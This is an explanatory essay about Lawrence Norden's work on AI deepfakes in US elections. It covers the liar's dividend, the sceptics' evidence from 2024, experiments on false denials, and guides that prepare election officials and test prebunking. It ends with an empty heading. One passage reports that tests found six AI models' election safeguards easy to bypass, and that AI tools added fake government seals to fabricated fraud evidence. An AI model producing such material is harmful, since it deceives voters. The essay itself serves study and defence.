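# Lawrence Norden on deepfakes, the liar's dividend and trusted election information

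## Norden's argument: believed fakes and denied evidence

Lawrence Norden is vice president for elections and government at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law that combines research with advocacy. Since 2023 he has written and testified about how artificial intelligence may affect elections in the United States, where state and local governments run the vote. He argues that voters may believe audio, images or video fabricated with AI, and that politicians may escape the consequences of real recordings by claiming that AI fabricated them.

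### From voting machines to AI

Norden worked on the security of voting equipment before he turned to AI. He was the lead author of *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006), a book on protecting elections in an electronic age, and according to his biography at Just Security, an online law journal, he sits on the board of advisers of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission. In those earlier years, many voting systems kept no paper record, so officials who doubted a machine's count had nothing to check it against. Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that by August 2026 virtually every place outside Louisiana had a paper record of each vote, and that officials audited those records.

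Public confidence in elections, however, declined. Norden said in the same interview that before 2016 most people took it for granted that the system worked. False stories about rigged machines and dumped ballots then spread on social media, and election officials, most of whom had been little known before 2020, began to receive threats. Around 30 per cent of the officials in the Brennan Center's regular poll report threats, abuse or harassment. A paper trail can settle whether a count was right, but it does little to reassure a voter who has just watched a convincing video of a poll worker destroying ballots. Norden's work on election administration therefore led him to study the information voters receive about it, and AI now produces a growing share of that information.

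### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to convincingly show something that did not happen. The word comes from pornography, where early users of the technique put celebrities' faces into sex videos. In *Deep Fakes* (2018), law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron extended it to every kind of hyper-realistic digital falsification. Norden and his Brennan Center colleague Daniel Weiner keep the word for media that depend on deep learning, the type of machine learning behind most current AI. In *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena* (2023), they point out that cruder editing can also deceive, citing a viral 2020 video, made without AI, in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appeared drunk.

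Chesney and Citron also coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by falsely calling real evidence fake. Most of the harms in their survey arise when people believe something false, whereas this one arises when they doubt something true. Suppose a genuine recording catches a politician taking a bribe. When convincing fakes were rare, he had to explain the recording. Once the public knows that software can produce such a recording, he can call it a deepfake, and some listeners, especially his supporters, will find the excuse plausible. He needs no technical skill or software to do this. Chesney and Citron describe a second, riskier method, in which the accused person makes a deepfake that seems to contradict the real evidence.

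The liar's dividend grows as people learn about deepfakes, which makes the two dangers hard to address together. As the public becomes more suspicious, it is harder to fool with a fabricated video but easier to fool with a false denial. Warning voters about deepfakes, as Norden does, therefore risks helping the liar unless the warning also gives voters some way to find out what is real.

### The 2023 statement to the Senate

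*AI Insight Forum* (Norden, 2023) is a five-page statement to the Senate's AI forum, dated 8 November. It covers five subjects, including voter suppression, the security of election offices and those offices' use of AI. Norden makes his argument about deepfakes across several of them.

Norden's argument starts from the claim that people have manipulated media for years, but generative AI lets them do it more cheaply, easily and swiftly. Weiner and Norden mention a professor who made a deepfake of himself in eight minutes for $11. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told nearly 5,000 New Hampshire voters to stay away from the state's primary. According to a lawsuit over the call, it cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, as Al Jazeera reported in *‘A lack of trust’* (2024). Norden had also made a deepfake of himself, for a presentation, by feeding old television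 interviews into an app. The face was a little blurry and the voice a little choppy, but he noted that the tools had improved since.

AI makes both fake text and fake video cheap to produce, so more people can attempt a deception. Norden told the senators that the language models behind chatbots could imitate election officials' websites or fill false news sites in minutes. He thought this was a particular risk in the United States, where millions of eligible voters live in counties with no lasting local newspaper.

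Norden offered two cases in which fakes had already reached voters. On the eve of Chicago's 2023 mayoral election, a fabricated recording made a candidate appear to recall a time when an officer could have killed 17 or 18 people without shocking anybody, according to Michael Waldman of the Brennan Center (2024). Days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, fake audio spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to talk about rigging the vote and doubling the price of beer. Other fake clips from the same days carried a notice that AI had made them, but only 15 seconds into a 20-second recording. Šimečka's party lost a close race.

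Norden wrote that the Slovak fakes had "possibly" skewed the election. Weiner went a little further and saw "a plausible case" that they affected the outcome, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Neither man offered a measurement of the effect, and a defeat that follows a fake may have had other causes. The two cases are better evidence that timing matters. When a recording surfaces days before the vote, journalists and campaigns have very little time to expose it, and a correction after the vote is too late to change any ballots.

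Norden gave much of his attention to fakes that imitate people who help run elections, a less obvious choice than candidates. An adversary could pose as a supervisor at a voting-machine company and ask an election worker for a password, or pose as an election official and make false claims about procedures and results. On Election Day, fabricated images could show a disaster at a polling place or workers turning eligible voters away. Norden later told Al Jazeera that a fake message in a boss's voice could tell poll workers to close their site early. These fakes exploit the trust that voters and staff place in people who hold these jobs, so they can work without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate. If election officials seem to tell a voter that her polling place has closed, she has good reason to stay home.

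Norden also wrote that politicians and others can deny true events by claiming that AI generated the evidence. He discussed this alongside efforts by foreign governments, such as Russia's, to make truth and falsehood harder to tell apart. He saw such denials happening prominently in the war in Israel and Gaza, though he described no particular incident, and he expected the same in future elections.

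In 2024, Norden gave the *Access Hollywood* tape as an American example. The tape, which emerged shortly before the 2016 election, was a genuine recording of Donald Trump boasting about grabbing women by the genitals. Norden told Al Jazeera that if similar audio leaked now, a candidate could easily call it fake, and the public would dismiss it more readily than a few years before. Waldman had already complained that Trump called any video that made him look bad a fake, so there is little doubt that politicians will try the excuse. Norden also predicted that listeners would accept it more often than they used to. That prediction needs a different kind of evidence, because a politician can cry "deepfake" without persuading anyone.

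### Local officials as targets

A deepfake of a county clerk may be harder to debunk than one of a president. Norden did not make this comparison in his Senate statement, but its passages on imitated officials and on counties without newspapers support it. The New Hampshire robocall shows why the difference could matter. Patricia Gingrich, a local Democratic official who answered the call, thought the voice sounded like Biden's but knew that he would never tell people not to vote. NBC News then revealed that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a magician to make the recording. A president has a familiar voice, well-known opinions and a national press that follows what he says. Few voters could recognise their county clerk's voice or say whether a surprising announcement was out of character, and a county without a newspaper may have no reporter to ring the office and ask.

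In 2018 a fake image showed Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the U.S. Constitution; in the real picture she was tearing up a shooting target. Chesney and Citron say the damage was limited because the original was already in wide circulation, journalists were watching the gun-control debate closely, and the fakes were poor. Many people still believed them. A deepfake of a clerk announcing new voting hours would be harder to contain, because there would be no original to compare it with, few journalists would be watching, and fakes have improved a great deal since 2018.

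In *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* (2024), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasts the Biden call, which people quickly discovered and remedied, with a fake of workers destroying ballots or of a local official talking about fraudulent votes, which could cause chaos in the days after an election. However, a fake of a clerk concerns only one county, and a doubtful voter can call the clerk's office, which is much easier to reach than a president. But the voter has to know to call the office, and the staff have to be ready for the question. Norden has therefore put much of his practical effort into preparing officials, including in Harris, Norden and colleagues' *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (2024), a guide that opens with a case study from Arizona.

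### Old threats made larger

Norden ended his Senate statement with a premise from Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, that AI will increase the "speed, scale, scope and sophistication" of threats to democracy. Norden took this to mean that the threats may not be new but will become more dangerous. He told Al Jazeera that people can produce misleading content without AI, which "just makes it easier to do at scale".

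Such deception has a long history. Forged letters made George Washington appear to doubt the cause of independence. Campaigns to deceive voters about when and where to vote have long targeted Black and Latino Americans. In 2017, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission millions of comments from invented citizens who wanted to end net neutrality, the rules that require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The bots ran on software older than generative AI.

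If AI mainly enlarges old threats, old laws should still apply to some of the people who use it. New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and Norden observed that the charges had "nothing to do with AI". A jury acquitted Kramer in 2025, so the example is weaker than it looked at the time. Norden also drew a broader conclusion from the premise, urging the senators to address the underlying problems, which he said included foreign interference, attacks on election workers and undisclosed money in politics. Critics could use the same premise to argue that if lies about elections already spread well without AI, making them easier to produce may add little.

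Norden later moved some way towards that concession. In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) asked whether the fears and hopes about AI in the 2024 election had been overhyped and answered "Yes and no". They wrote that the worst outcomes had not happened and that it would be a stretch to say AI had transformed the election. They attributed this partly to the technology being new, and expected both attackers and defenders to use it more fully within a few years.

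By 2026 fabricated evidence of fraud had become a central concern. Norden told Hendrix that the stories hardly change: mail ballots are untrustworthy, an election worker is stuffing the ballot box, new ballots have turned up after the polls closed. AI can now supply a photograph or an official-looking document for each. For a Brennan Center brief that August, Norden and his colleagues asked AI tools for such material, and the tools often added convincing details that nobody had requested, such as government seals. In September, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris 2026) reported that the election safeguards of six popular AI models proved easy to bypass in tests. By then Norden was also worried that the president and his administration were themselves repeating falsehoods about elections and had cut back the federal support that used to help local officials answer them. The 2023 statement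 did not include this concern.

### The weight he gives to denial

Norden writes far more about fakes that people believe than about real evidence that people deny. The five-page Senate statement mentions the liar's dividend in only one sentence. Weiner and Norden argue for regulating political deepfakes chiefly to protect an informed electorate and the integrity of the electoral process, and the dangers they describe under both headings are false depictions that voters believe. The introduction and summary of the 2025 agenda are also about deceptive content, and the liar's dividend did not come up in the long interview of August 2026. Norden's remarks about the *Access Hollywood* tape discuss it more fully than any of these sources.

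Josh Goldstein and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote the Brennan Center's best-known essay on the subject, *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (2024). It was written for a series on AI and democracy that CSET says it convened with the Brennan Center. The essay's analysis of when a false denial benefits the person making it is theirs, not Norden's.

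The proposed remedies share this imbalance. The first item on Norden's 2023 list of requests to Congress was a rule requiring campaigns and other paid political advertisers to label misleading AI-generated images, audio and video. Such a label can warn viewers about a fake, but it doesn't help a voter when a politician disowns a genuine recording. Digital signatures for verified content, also on the list, could help because they let someone show that a file is authentic. However, they would work only if the person who made the recording was able and willing to sign it, and a leaked tape may well be unsigned.

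## Is the threat as large as Norden says?

Researchers who doubt Norden's warning mostly dispute the danger from fakes that people believe, which they argue change few votes. They accept that politicians can benefit from calling real evidence fake. The two dangers therefore need separate evidence, and much of the evidence on fakes comes from the 2024 elections.

### Why a convincing fake may change few votes

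A fabricated video affects an election only if some voters see it, believe it, and then vote differently or stay at home. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) argue that AI makes such videos cheaper to produce but does little to help them reach voters or change their minds.

Their case rests on research into political campaigns, which have more money and practice than most forgers. Spending on the 2024 elections in the United States exceeded $15 billion. Yet two political scientists who pooled 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate voters chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with only a small effect on turnout.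 In 2020, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the presidential election. Turnout and opinions of the candidates did not measurably change.

Simon and Altay also doubt that better fakes deceive more people. The people who consume most political misinformation look for stories that suit their views, and a crude edit or an old photograph with a new caption is good enough for them. Viewers also judge a video by who shares it, so a poor phone recording shared by the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger.

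This argument is strong for fakes meant to change opinions of a candidate, but weaker for the fakes of election officials that worry Norden, which can keep voters at home without changing their political views. Simon and Altay observe that people quickly accept plain facts from sources they trust, as they did the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died. A forger who imitates the county clerk exploits that trust. Simon and Altay also allow that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates, which is the situation in a county without a newspaper.

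### The record of 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They judged that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

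Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to produce without AI, for example by using a photo editor or a voice actor. Some of the year's effective fakes needed less than that. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

A few hundred dollars is little to pay for one fake of a president, but a lower price matters more to someone who wants thousands of fakes. At $300 each, a fake announcement for each of the roughly 3,000 counties in the United States would cost $900,000, compared with $3,000 at the $1 reported for the New Hampshire robocall. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution is the harder part. AI doesn't make it cheaper to put a message in front of voters, and a robocaller still has to place the calls.

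The database holds only known cases, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be missing many. But other counts also found little AI. Simon and Altay cite a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India that found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up 1.9 per cent of the material that fact-checkers examined. The News Literacy Project found AI in about 6 per cent of the false claims it tracked about the American election.

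Even a low share of fakes can include one that affects an election, and people usually cite Slovakia as the example. The sceptics point to other reasons for Michal Šimečka's defeat, including many voters' distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia. But they do not measure the fake recording's effect either, so it remains unclear whether it contributed to his defeat.

Norden's scenario of a fake election worker has happened in the United States. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* describes Russia-linked fake videos that appeared to show an official destroying ballots marked for Trump. A sceptic could reply that such a video can be made without AI, using only an actor, a room and some envelopes.

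Norden had borrowed Bruce Schneier's premise about speed and scale for his Senate statement. Schneier told PolitiFact in *Not the AI election* (2024) that AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about federal hurricane relief. In the same article, the political scientist Daniel Schiff said that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. They could do that without changing the election result, and a count of fakes would not measure that effect. Simon and Altay's conclusion allows for such an effect, since they say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

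### Trial run or false alarm

In February 2025, Panditharatne and colleagues, including Norden, conceded that the worst had not happened, but they called 2024 a pilot and forecast fuller use of AI later. Foreign adversaries had used AI to fill copycat news sites, campaigns had used it to make misleading ads, and activists had used it to try to suppress voting. The forecast relied on a comparison with business, where investment in AI had been enormous since 2022 but forecasters did not expect American companies to adopt it widely until the second half of the decade. They added that some uses of AI in 2024 might not come to light for months or years.

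Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people have made such forecasts before. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, and the release of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 prompted the same worry. As early as 1912, a bill in Congress would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent. A prediction that the damage will come with the next generation of tools is hard to refute, because forecasters can move the date back after a quiet election. Still, what happened in 2024 is a poor guide to what people will do with much better tools and several more years of practice.

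*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers one explanation for why deceptive uses were so few. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because they wanted to limit legal and reputational risks. The study contrasts this with explanations based on the quality, cost and distribution of deepfakes, including Kapoor and Narayanan's. If fear of lawsuits and embarrassment held creators back, better software alone would not change their behaviour, but weaker enforcement or a more tolerant public might.

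*American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, published by The American Prospect in April 2026, seven months before the midterm elections, reported experts' advice that voters should take more care over what they see online, especially where governments and technology companies fail to help them. If deepfakes are as widespread as the headline suggests, that would weaken the sceptics' claim that AI plays a small part in political misinformation. It would not answer their main argument, that votes are hard to change. To answer that, researchers would need to show that voters who encountered a fake behaved differently from similar voters who did not. They could, for instance, compare turnout in households that received a false robocall with turnout among their neighbours.

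### Experiments on false denial

Kapoor and Narayanan call the liar's dividend a real danger but do not address it in their essay. Simon and Altay also call the risk real, but they doubt that AI adds much to what liars could already do. They argue that politicians have always denied embarrassing stories, and that whether a denial succeeds depends mainly on how much the public already trusts the person making it.

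Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effects of false denials in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They wrote in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that they began thinking about the subject in 2018, when the comedian Jordan Peele released a deepfake of Barack Obama.

Participants learned of a real scandal in which a politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The researchers used four politicians, two from each party, who had all left politics, because they did not want to influence anyone's vote. Participants either watched a video of the remark or read a transcript. They then saw either no response from the politician or a denial that the researchers had written for him. One version of the denial suggested that nobody can know what is true when there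 is so much false information. The other rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support him, defend him, vote for him and give him money.

The table shows how much each denial raised support, compared with staying silent, in the two experiments that used video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers in this field usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

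| Type of denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | not significant | not significant |
| Rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 | not significant | 0.14 |

Denying a scandal reported in text raised support for the politician by enough to matter. In the 2021 experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a denial. Across the experiments, the rallying denial raised support in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations among people who shared the politician's party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

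Disputing video footage worked much less well for a politician than disputing a written account of his words. Three of the four video tests found no significant gain. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the politician in the video condition claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than saying that a written story was untrue.

One of the five experiments, which bears directly on Simon and Altay's doubt, compared three responses to a written scandal: an apology, a simple denial, and a denial that also blamed misinformation. Blaming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but only 0.06 more than a simple denial, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the dividend may therefore be the ordinary reward for lying, which politicians enjoyed long before AI. But this experiment used no video. A politician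 accused in print can simply deny saying something, but if voters have watched him say it, he also needs to explain where the footage came from, which he can do by calling it a deepfake.

The denials had a less clear effect on what people believed. Three of the experiments found no significant change in belief in the scandal. In the last one, participants were asked more plainly whether the politician had "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 to about 35 per cent. Some participants may have accepted the denial as a reason to stay loyal without believing it.

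### Video since 2022

The experiments ended in November 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in the 2021 experiment to 8 per cent in the 2022 repeat. The rallying denial failed against video in 2021 but worked in 2022. Growing familiarity with deepfakes is one possible reason, but the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different survey company to recruit participants.

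Video probably resisted false denials because viewers thought it was hard to fake. They have much less reason to think so now, so the 2021 results offer little reassurance. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that politicians who falsely called genuine video a deepfake received higher ratings for leadership ability. Their ratings rose because people wrongly believed the video was a deepfake, which is how Chesney and Citron expected the liar's dividend to work. The study measured leadership ratings, not votes, but it found this effect for video, which had mostly withstood false denials a few years earlier.

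Two findings that Simon and Altay cite also seem less reassuring when applied to the liar's dividend. A small German experiment found that people who had seen deepfakes considered media of every type less credible, even after they learned that what they had seen was fake. A review covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries found that they were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Simon and Altay use the review to show that voters are not gullible, but voters' doubts about true news could also help a politician disown a real recording.

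### When a false denial pays

Goldstein and Lohn approach the problem from the liar's side. CSET's summary of their essay describes an analysis of the factors that determine, in a would-be liar's mind, what he can expect to gain by calling true content fake. One simple way to write the calculation down is that a false denial pays when

*p* × *G* > *q* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that voters believe the denial, *G* is what the politician gains if they do, *q* is the chance that someone exposes the lie, and *C* is what he loses if that happens. The chances *p* and *q* need not add up to one, since some voters may still believe a denial after journalists disprove it.

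Suppose a genuine recording shows a candidate insulting his own voters, and he considers claiming that it is fake. All the numbers here are invented. A successful denial would save him 10,000 votes, and being exposed as a liar would lose him 6,000. When convincing fakes are rare, he estimates a 20 per cent chance of being believed and a 70 per cent chance of being exposed. His expected gain is 2,000 votes and his expected loss is 4,200, so he does better to keep quiet. Once everyone knows that software can produce such a recording, he puts the chances for the same recording at 50 and 40 per cent. His expected gain rises to 5,000 votes and his expected loss falls to 2,400, so he now does better to lie.

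Goldstein and Lohn found no single solution, but they recommended stronger norms against such lies, technology to verify where content came from, and help for the public in telling real from fake. Each acts on a different part of the formula. If verification raised the chance of exposure to 90 per cent, the liar's expected loss would be 5,400 votes, more than he could expect to gain. If stronger norms raised the loss from exposure to 15,000 votes, his expected loss would be 6,000, which would also deter him. If the public became discerning enough to cut his chance of being believed to 20 per cent, his expected gain would fall to 2,000 votes, too few to make the lie worthwhile.

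The penalty for exposure may be the weakest part of this defence. In one of Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's experiments, some participants read a fact-check after the false denial. The fact-check erased the politician's gain but left him no worse off than if he had said nothing. The gain in that test was only 0.08 standard deviations, so the result is tentative. If it holds more widely, a politician risks little by lying, and even a slim chance of being believed makes the lie worthwhile.

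### Real evidence called fake

In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake photographs of a crowd greeting her plane. The crowd was real. Thousands of people were there, and journalists took their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). Supporters of the claim pointed out that the side of the plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. The denial quickly failed to change the factual record, but that does not show how many of Trump's supporters believed him. He won the election three months later, so any political damage from the claim was not enough to stop him.

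A politician's opponents can also claim that a video is fake. When Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a long illness, critics said it was a deepfake. The allegation helped provoke a failed coup in January 2019, although no one had proved it. The video's authenticity remained in dispute.

Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, made the same kind of denial without needing deepfakes. After recordings emerged of him making derogatory comments about women and Black people, he called them "phony, engineered tapes" in 2017. Experts confirmed that they were genuine, but Fouts stayed in office and won another term in 2019. His voters may have believed him, or they may have had other reasons to keep him. Thousands of people saw the crowd around Harris's plane, but the recordings had no comparable group of witnesses, so a voter who distrusted the experts had little else to go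 on.

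## Election officials as the source voters check

When a rumour is about voting itself, an election official usually knows whether it is true. A county clerk, for example, knows whether a polling place has closed and which ballots her staff have counted. Norden's main practical proposal is that voters and reporters should be able to check such facts quickly with election officials. He developed it with David Evan Harris, a former Facebook research manager; Noah Praetz, who used to run elections in Cook County, Illinois; and Elizabeth Howard, a former Virginia election official. Their guide for election offices came out in May 2024.

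### The Arizona exercise

The guide grew out of a two-day exercise in December 2023. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, held it with the Brennan Center, the Institute for the Future and Praetz's consultancy, the Elections Group. Election staff, IT specialists, police and emergency managers came from 14 of the state's 15 counties. Most worked in ten teams of eight to ten, each running an invented county.

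The teams had budgets for security measures such as staff training and backup phone lines, and the organisers deliberately made the budgets too small to cover everything. A team that paid for training against phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up their passwords, was spared that attack. The organisers also used free or cheap AI tools to make false material for the teams. In one recording, a state official seemed to tell polling places to stay open because of a nonexistent court order. Fake photographs on social media linked an election official to a crime.

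The organisers mostly waited until the end of the second day to reveal what was fake. By then, Harris and colleagues report, many participants were asking callers for credentials and checking instructions in group chats with the secretary of state's office and the police. Checking with the supposed sender through another channel works equally well however convincing a recording is, because the official doesn't have to judge whether it is real.

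In later exercises based on the guide, trainers left voicemails in which a state official seemed to ask for something unusual. Praetz said in Governing's *How Local Election Officials Can Prepare for the Risks of AI* that it took a couple of these voicemails before anyone asked whether the voice was real. Barbara Byrum, the clerk of Ingham County, Michigan, recognised a fake video of her state's elections director because she knew how he spoke and moved his hands. She was less sure what she would do with a text message or email from the state's chief election lawyer. Norden said he and his colleagues had sent a checklist based on this training to every election official in the country.

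### One deepfake from start to finish

In the guide's first scenario, a foreign adversary makes a deepfake of an election official giving false instructions about how to vote. A few minutes of the official speaking in an old recording of a city council meeting would be enough to make it.

An election office should start preparing long before a deepfake video appears. Staff should secure the office's website and social media accounts, rehearse a response and introduce themselves to local reporters. A lawyer should check whether state law forbids impersonating a government official, and whether that law also protects poll workers and volunteers.

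Once the video appears, staff save links, screenshots and copies in case whoever posted it deletes it, then confirm that it is fake. Harris and colleagues list clues such as robotic speech and lips that do not match the words, and suggest detection software, though they warn that it makes mistakes. Such clues are much less useful now that fakes have improved. But the official knows what she said, which is better evidence than any software can provide.

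The office then reports the video to the social media companies, the state's chief election official, the FBI and a national centre where election offices share information about threats. If the video seems to be gaining an audience, the office also publishes a correction on its website and social media accounts, emails community leaders and calls the reporters it knows.

Staff have to judge whether the video has spread far enough to need a public answer. States United, an organisation that supports state officials who oversee elections, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the 2024 Election* that repeating a falsehood to refute it may do more harm than good. The judgement is especially hard with private messages. In another of the guide's scenarios, the wrong locations for ballot drop boxes spread through a large WhatsApp group. WhatsApp cannot read the encrypted messages unless a user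 reports them, so the clerk may not learn of the rumour until voters turn up in the wrong place.

### Making an office easy to check

A forger can publish a false correction as easily as a false announcement, so voters need a way to recognise the real election office. Harris and colleagues advise every office to put its official information on a website ending in .gov, an address only government bodies can register, and to link to that site from every social media account. Verification badges are weaker evidence because some platforms sell them. The guide describes a forged post from an account with a badge. The post warns that immigration agents may detain people near polling places, and links to a copy of the election office's website with an address ending in .com.

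Offices should also open accounts on platforms they do not plan to use, so nobody else can take the name, and search regularly for impostors. They should give reporters their phone numbers and account names well before the election. In a county without a newspaper, offices would rely more on the community groups the guide also recommends contacting, such as unions, chambers of commerce and veterans' organisations.

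Harris and colleagues want an election office to be able to post a message on its website and all its accounts within 30 minutes. Staff rehearse for this target by timing themselves as they post a notice about where to find official information. A rehearsal can reveal that nobody on duty has the website password. The 30 minutes don't include the time staff would need to find out what had happened at a distant polling place.

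Voters can also call the election office, but its phone lines may fail when voters need them most. In August 2023 the talk show host Charlie Kirk urged people to "break the phone lines" of New Hampshire's secretary of state, and hundreds of calls followed. AI could place many more calls, each asking a plausible question under a name from the voter roll. The guide therefore advises offices to have other ways of answering voters and to keep a separate line for staff.

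In their 2025 agenda, Panditharatne and colleagues proposed adding digital signatures to official documents, images and recordings. To sign a file, the office's software calculates a short code from its contents and encrypts the code with a key that only the office holds. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature. The check fails if somebody has altered the file or signed it with another key. The signature can travel with the file as part of its provenance data, the record of where it came from and how it has changed. Panditharatne and colleagues called on state and federal agencies to test these tools with election offices, starting with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helped states protect their election systems.

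Digital signatures are of little use if voters do not know to look for them. Panditharatne and colleagues estimated that a national campaign to educate voters about AI would cost $126 million, less than a dollar for each registered voter. They based the estimate on 2020, when 23 states spent $65 million in private grants telling voters about their options and about safety during the pandemic. The campaign would teach people to look for .gov addresses, verified accounts and digital signatures.

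Some of these steps are better at exposing a fake, and others at defending real material that somebody has called fake.

| Step | When a fake imitates the office | When someone calls the office's real material fake |
|---|---|---|
| .gov site and linked accounts | Voters can see that the office did not post it | Voters can find the original |
| Quick public statement | The office can give the correct facts | The office can confirm that the material is its own |
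| Press and community contacts | Reporters can check before repeating it | Reporters can confirm where it came from |
| Page answering common rumours | Voters may already know the facts | Little help |
| Digital signature | Little help unless the office signs everything | Anyone can check who signed it and whether it has changed |

If a losing candidate claimed that AI generated the county's footage of the ballot count, a digital signature would show that the county had issued the footage and that nobody had altered it since. But signatures reduce the liar's dividend only for material the election office produces, not for leaked recordings of candidates.

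An election clerk caught mishandling ballots in a genuine recording might also be tempted to call it a deepfake, and the trust that Norden wants voters to place in her would make the denial more convincing. Somebody outside her office would have to check her claim against the paper ballots and other records.

### Answering rumours in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim, or giving them the facts that answer it, before they encounter it. The guide recommends that election offices publish a "rumor control" page for false claims they can expect, and answer common questions on their websites, on social media, in recorded phone messages and in the press. This is practical because, as Norden says, the same stories return at every election. CISA had such a page, called Rumor vs. Reality, and two research teams used material from it in experiments.

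*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of answering claims of fraud. The first experiment involved 3,772 Americans just before the 2022 midterms. One group read prebunking articles about safeguards for mail ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and voter lists. Another read about Republican judges, governors and officials who had affirmed Joe Biden's 2020 victory, against their party's interest. A control group read about subjects such as hiking and sauces.

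In the control group, 71.8 per cent said that Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner, compared with 75.4 per cent of those who read the prebunking articles and 76.1 per cent of those who read about the Republicans' statements. Among Republican participants, the figures were 32.5, 38.5 and 43.8 per cent. The effects of the prebunking lasted somewhat longer, since its readers still believed there had been less fraud about a month later, when most effects of the Republicans' statements were too small to detect.

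The second experiment, with 2,949 participants, took place in Brazil in February 2023, after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed Congress. In the control group, 56.6 per cent had confidence in the 2022 election, compared with 63.4 per cent of those given prebunking and 64.2 per cent of those given statements affirming the result, mostly from Bolsonaro's allies. Prebunking reduced belief in fraud more than the statements did.

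In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could write the prebunking. They gave a language model CISA's facts and an article promoting a rumour, and had it write a reply. In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either one of these replies or an article about remote work. Everyone then read a lightly edited article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted the rumour. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among those without prebunking, but fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had it. Belief in the prebunked group was still lower a week later. The prebunking worked in both parties and among independents, and the researchers found no sign that it backfired. Articles written entirely by AI did as well as those that people had helped to refine.

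The team repeated the test with 5,432 voters in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*). Most talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. Prebunking lowered belief in the rumour by 0.32 points at first and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. It also reduced belief in rumours it did not cover.

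Prebunking had a weaker effect on trust in elections generally. Confidence in the national count rose by 0.16 points, but by the second survey the gain had shrunk and could no longer be distinguished from chance. Trump had won by then, and Republicans' confidence had risen by far more than any gain from prebunking. A rumour page can correct a mistaken belief about voter lists, but voters' trust in the result depends more on whether their side wins.

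These experiments also tested prebunking under easier conditions than those of an election. Carey and colleagues made participants spend at least ten seconds on each article and answer a question about it, and those who got it wrong had to reread the article. A county can't require this of visitors to its rumour page, and the people most likely to believe a rumour may never open it. Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* reported similar doubts among outside experts. Both teams tested written claims, so their results provide little evidence of how prebunking would work against a convincing video.

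### Whether warnings spread doubt

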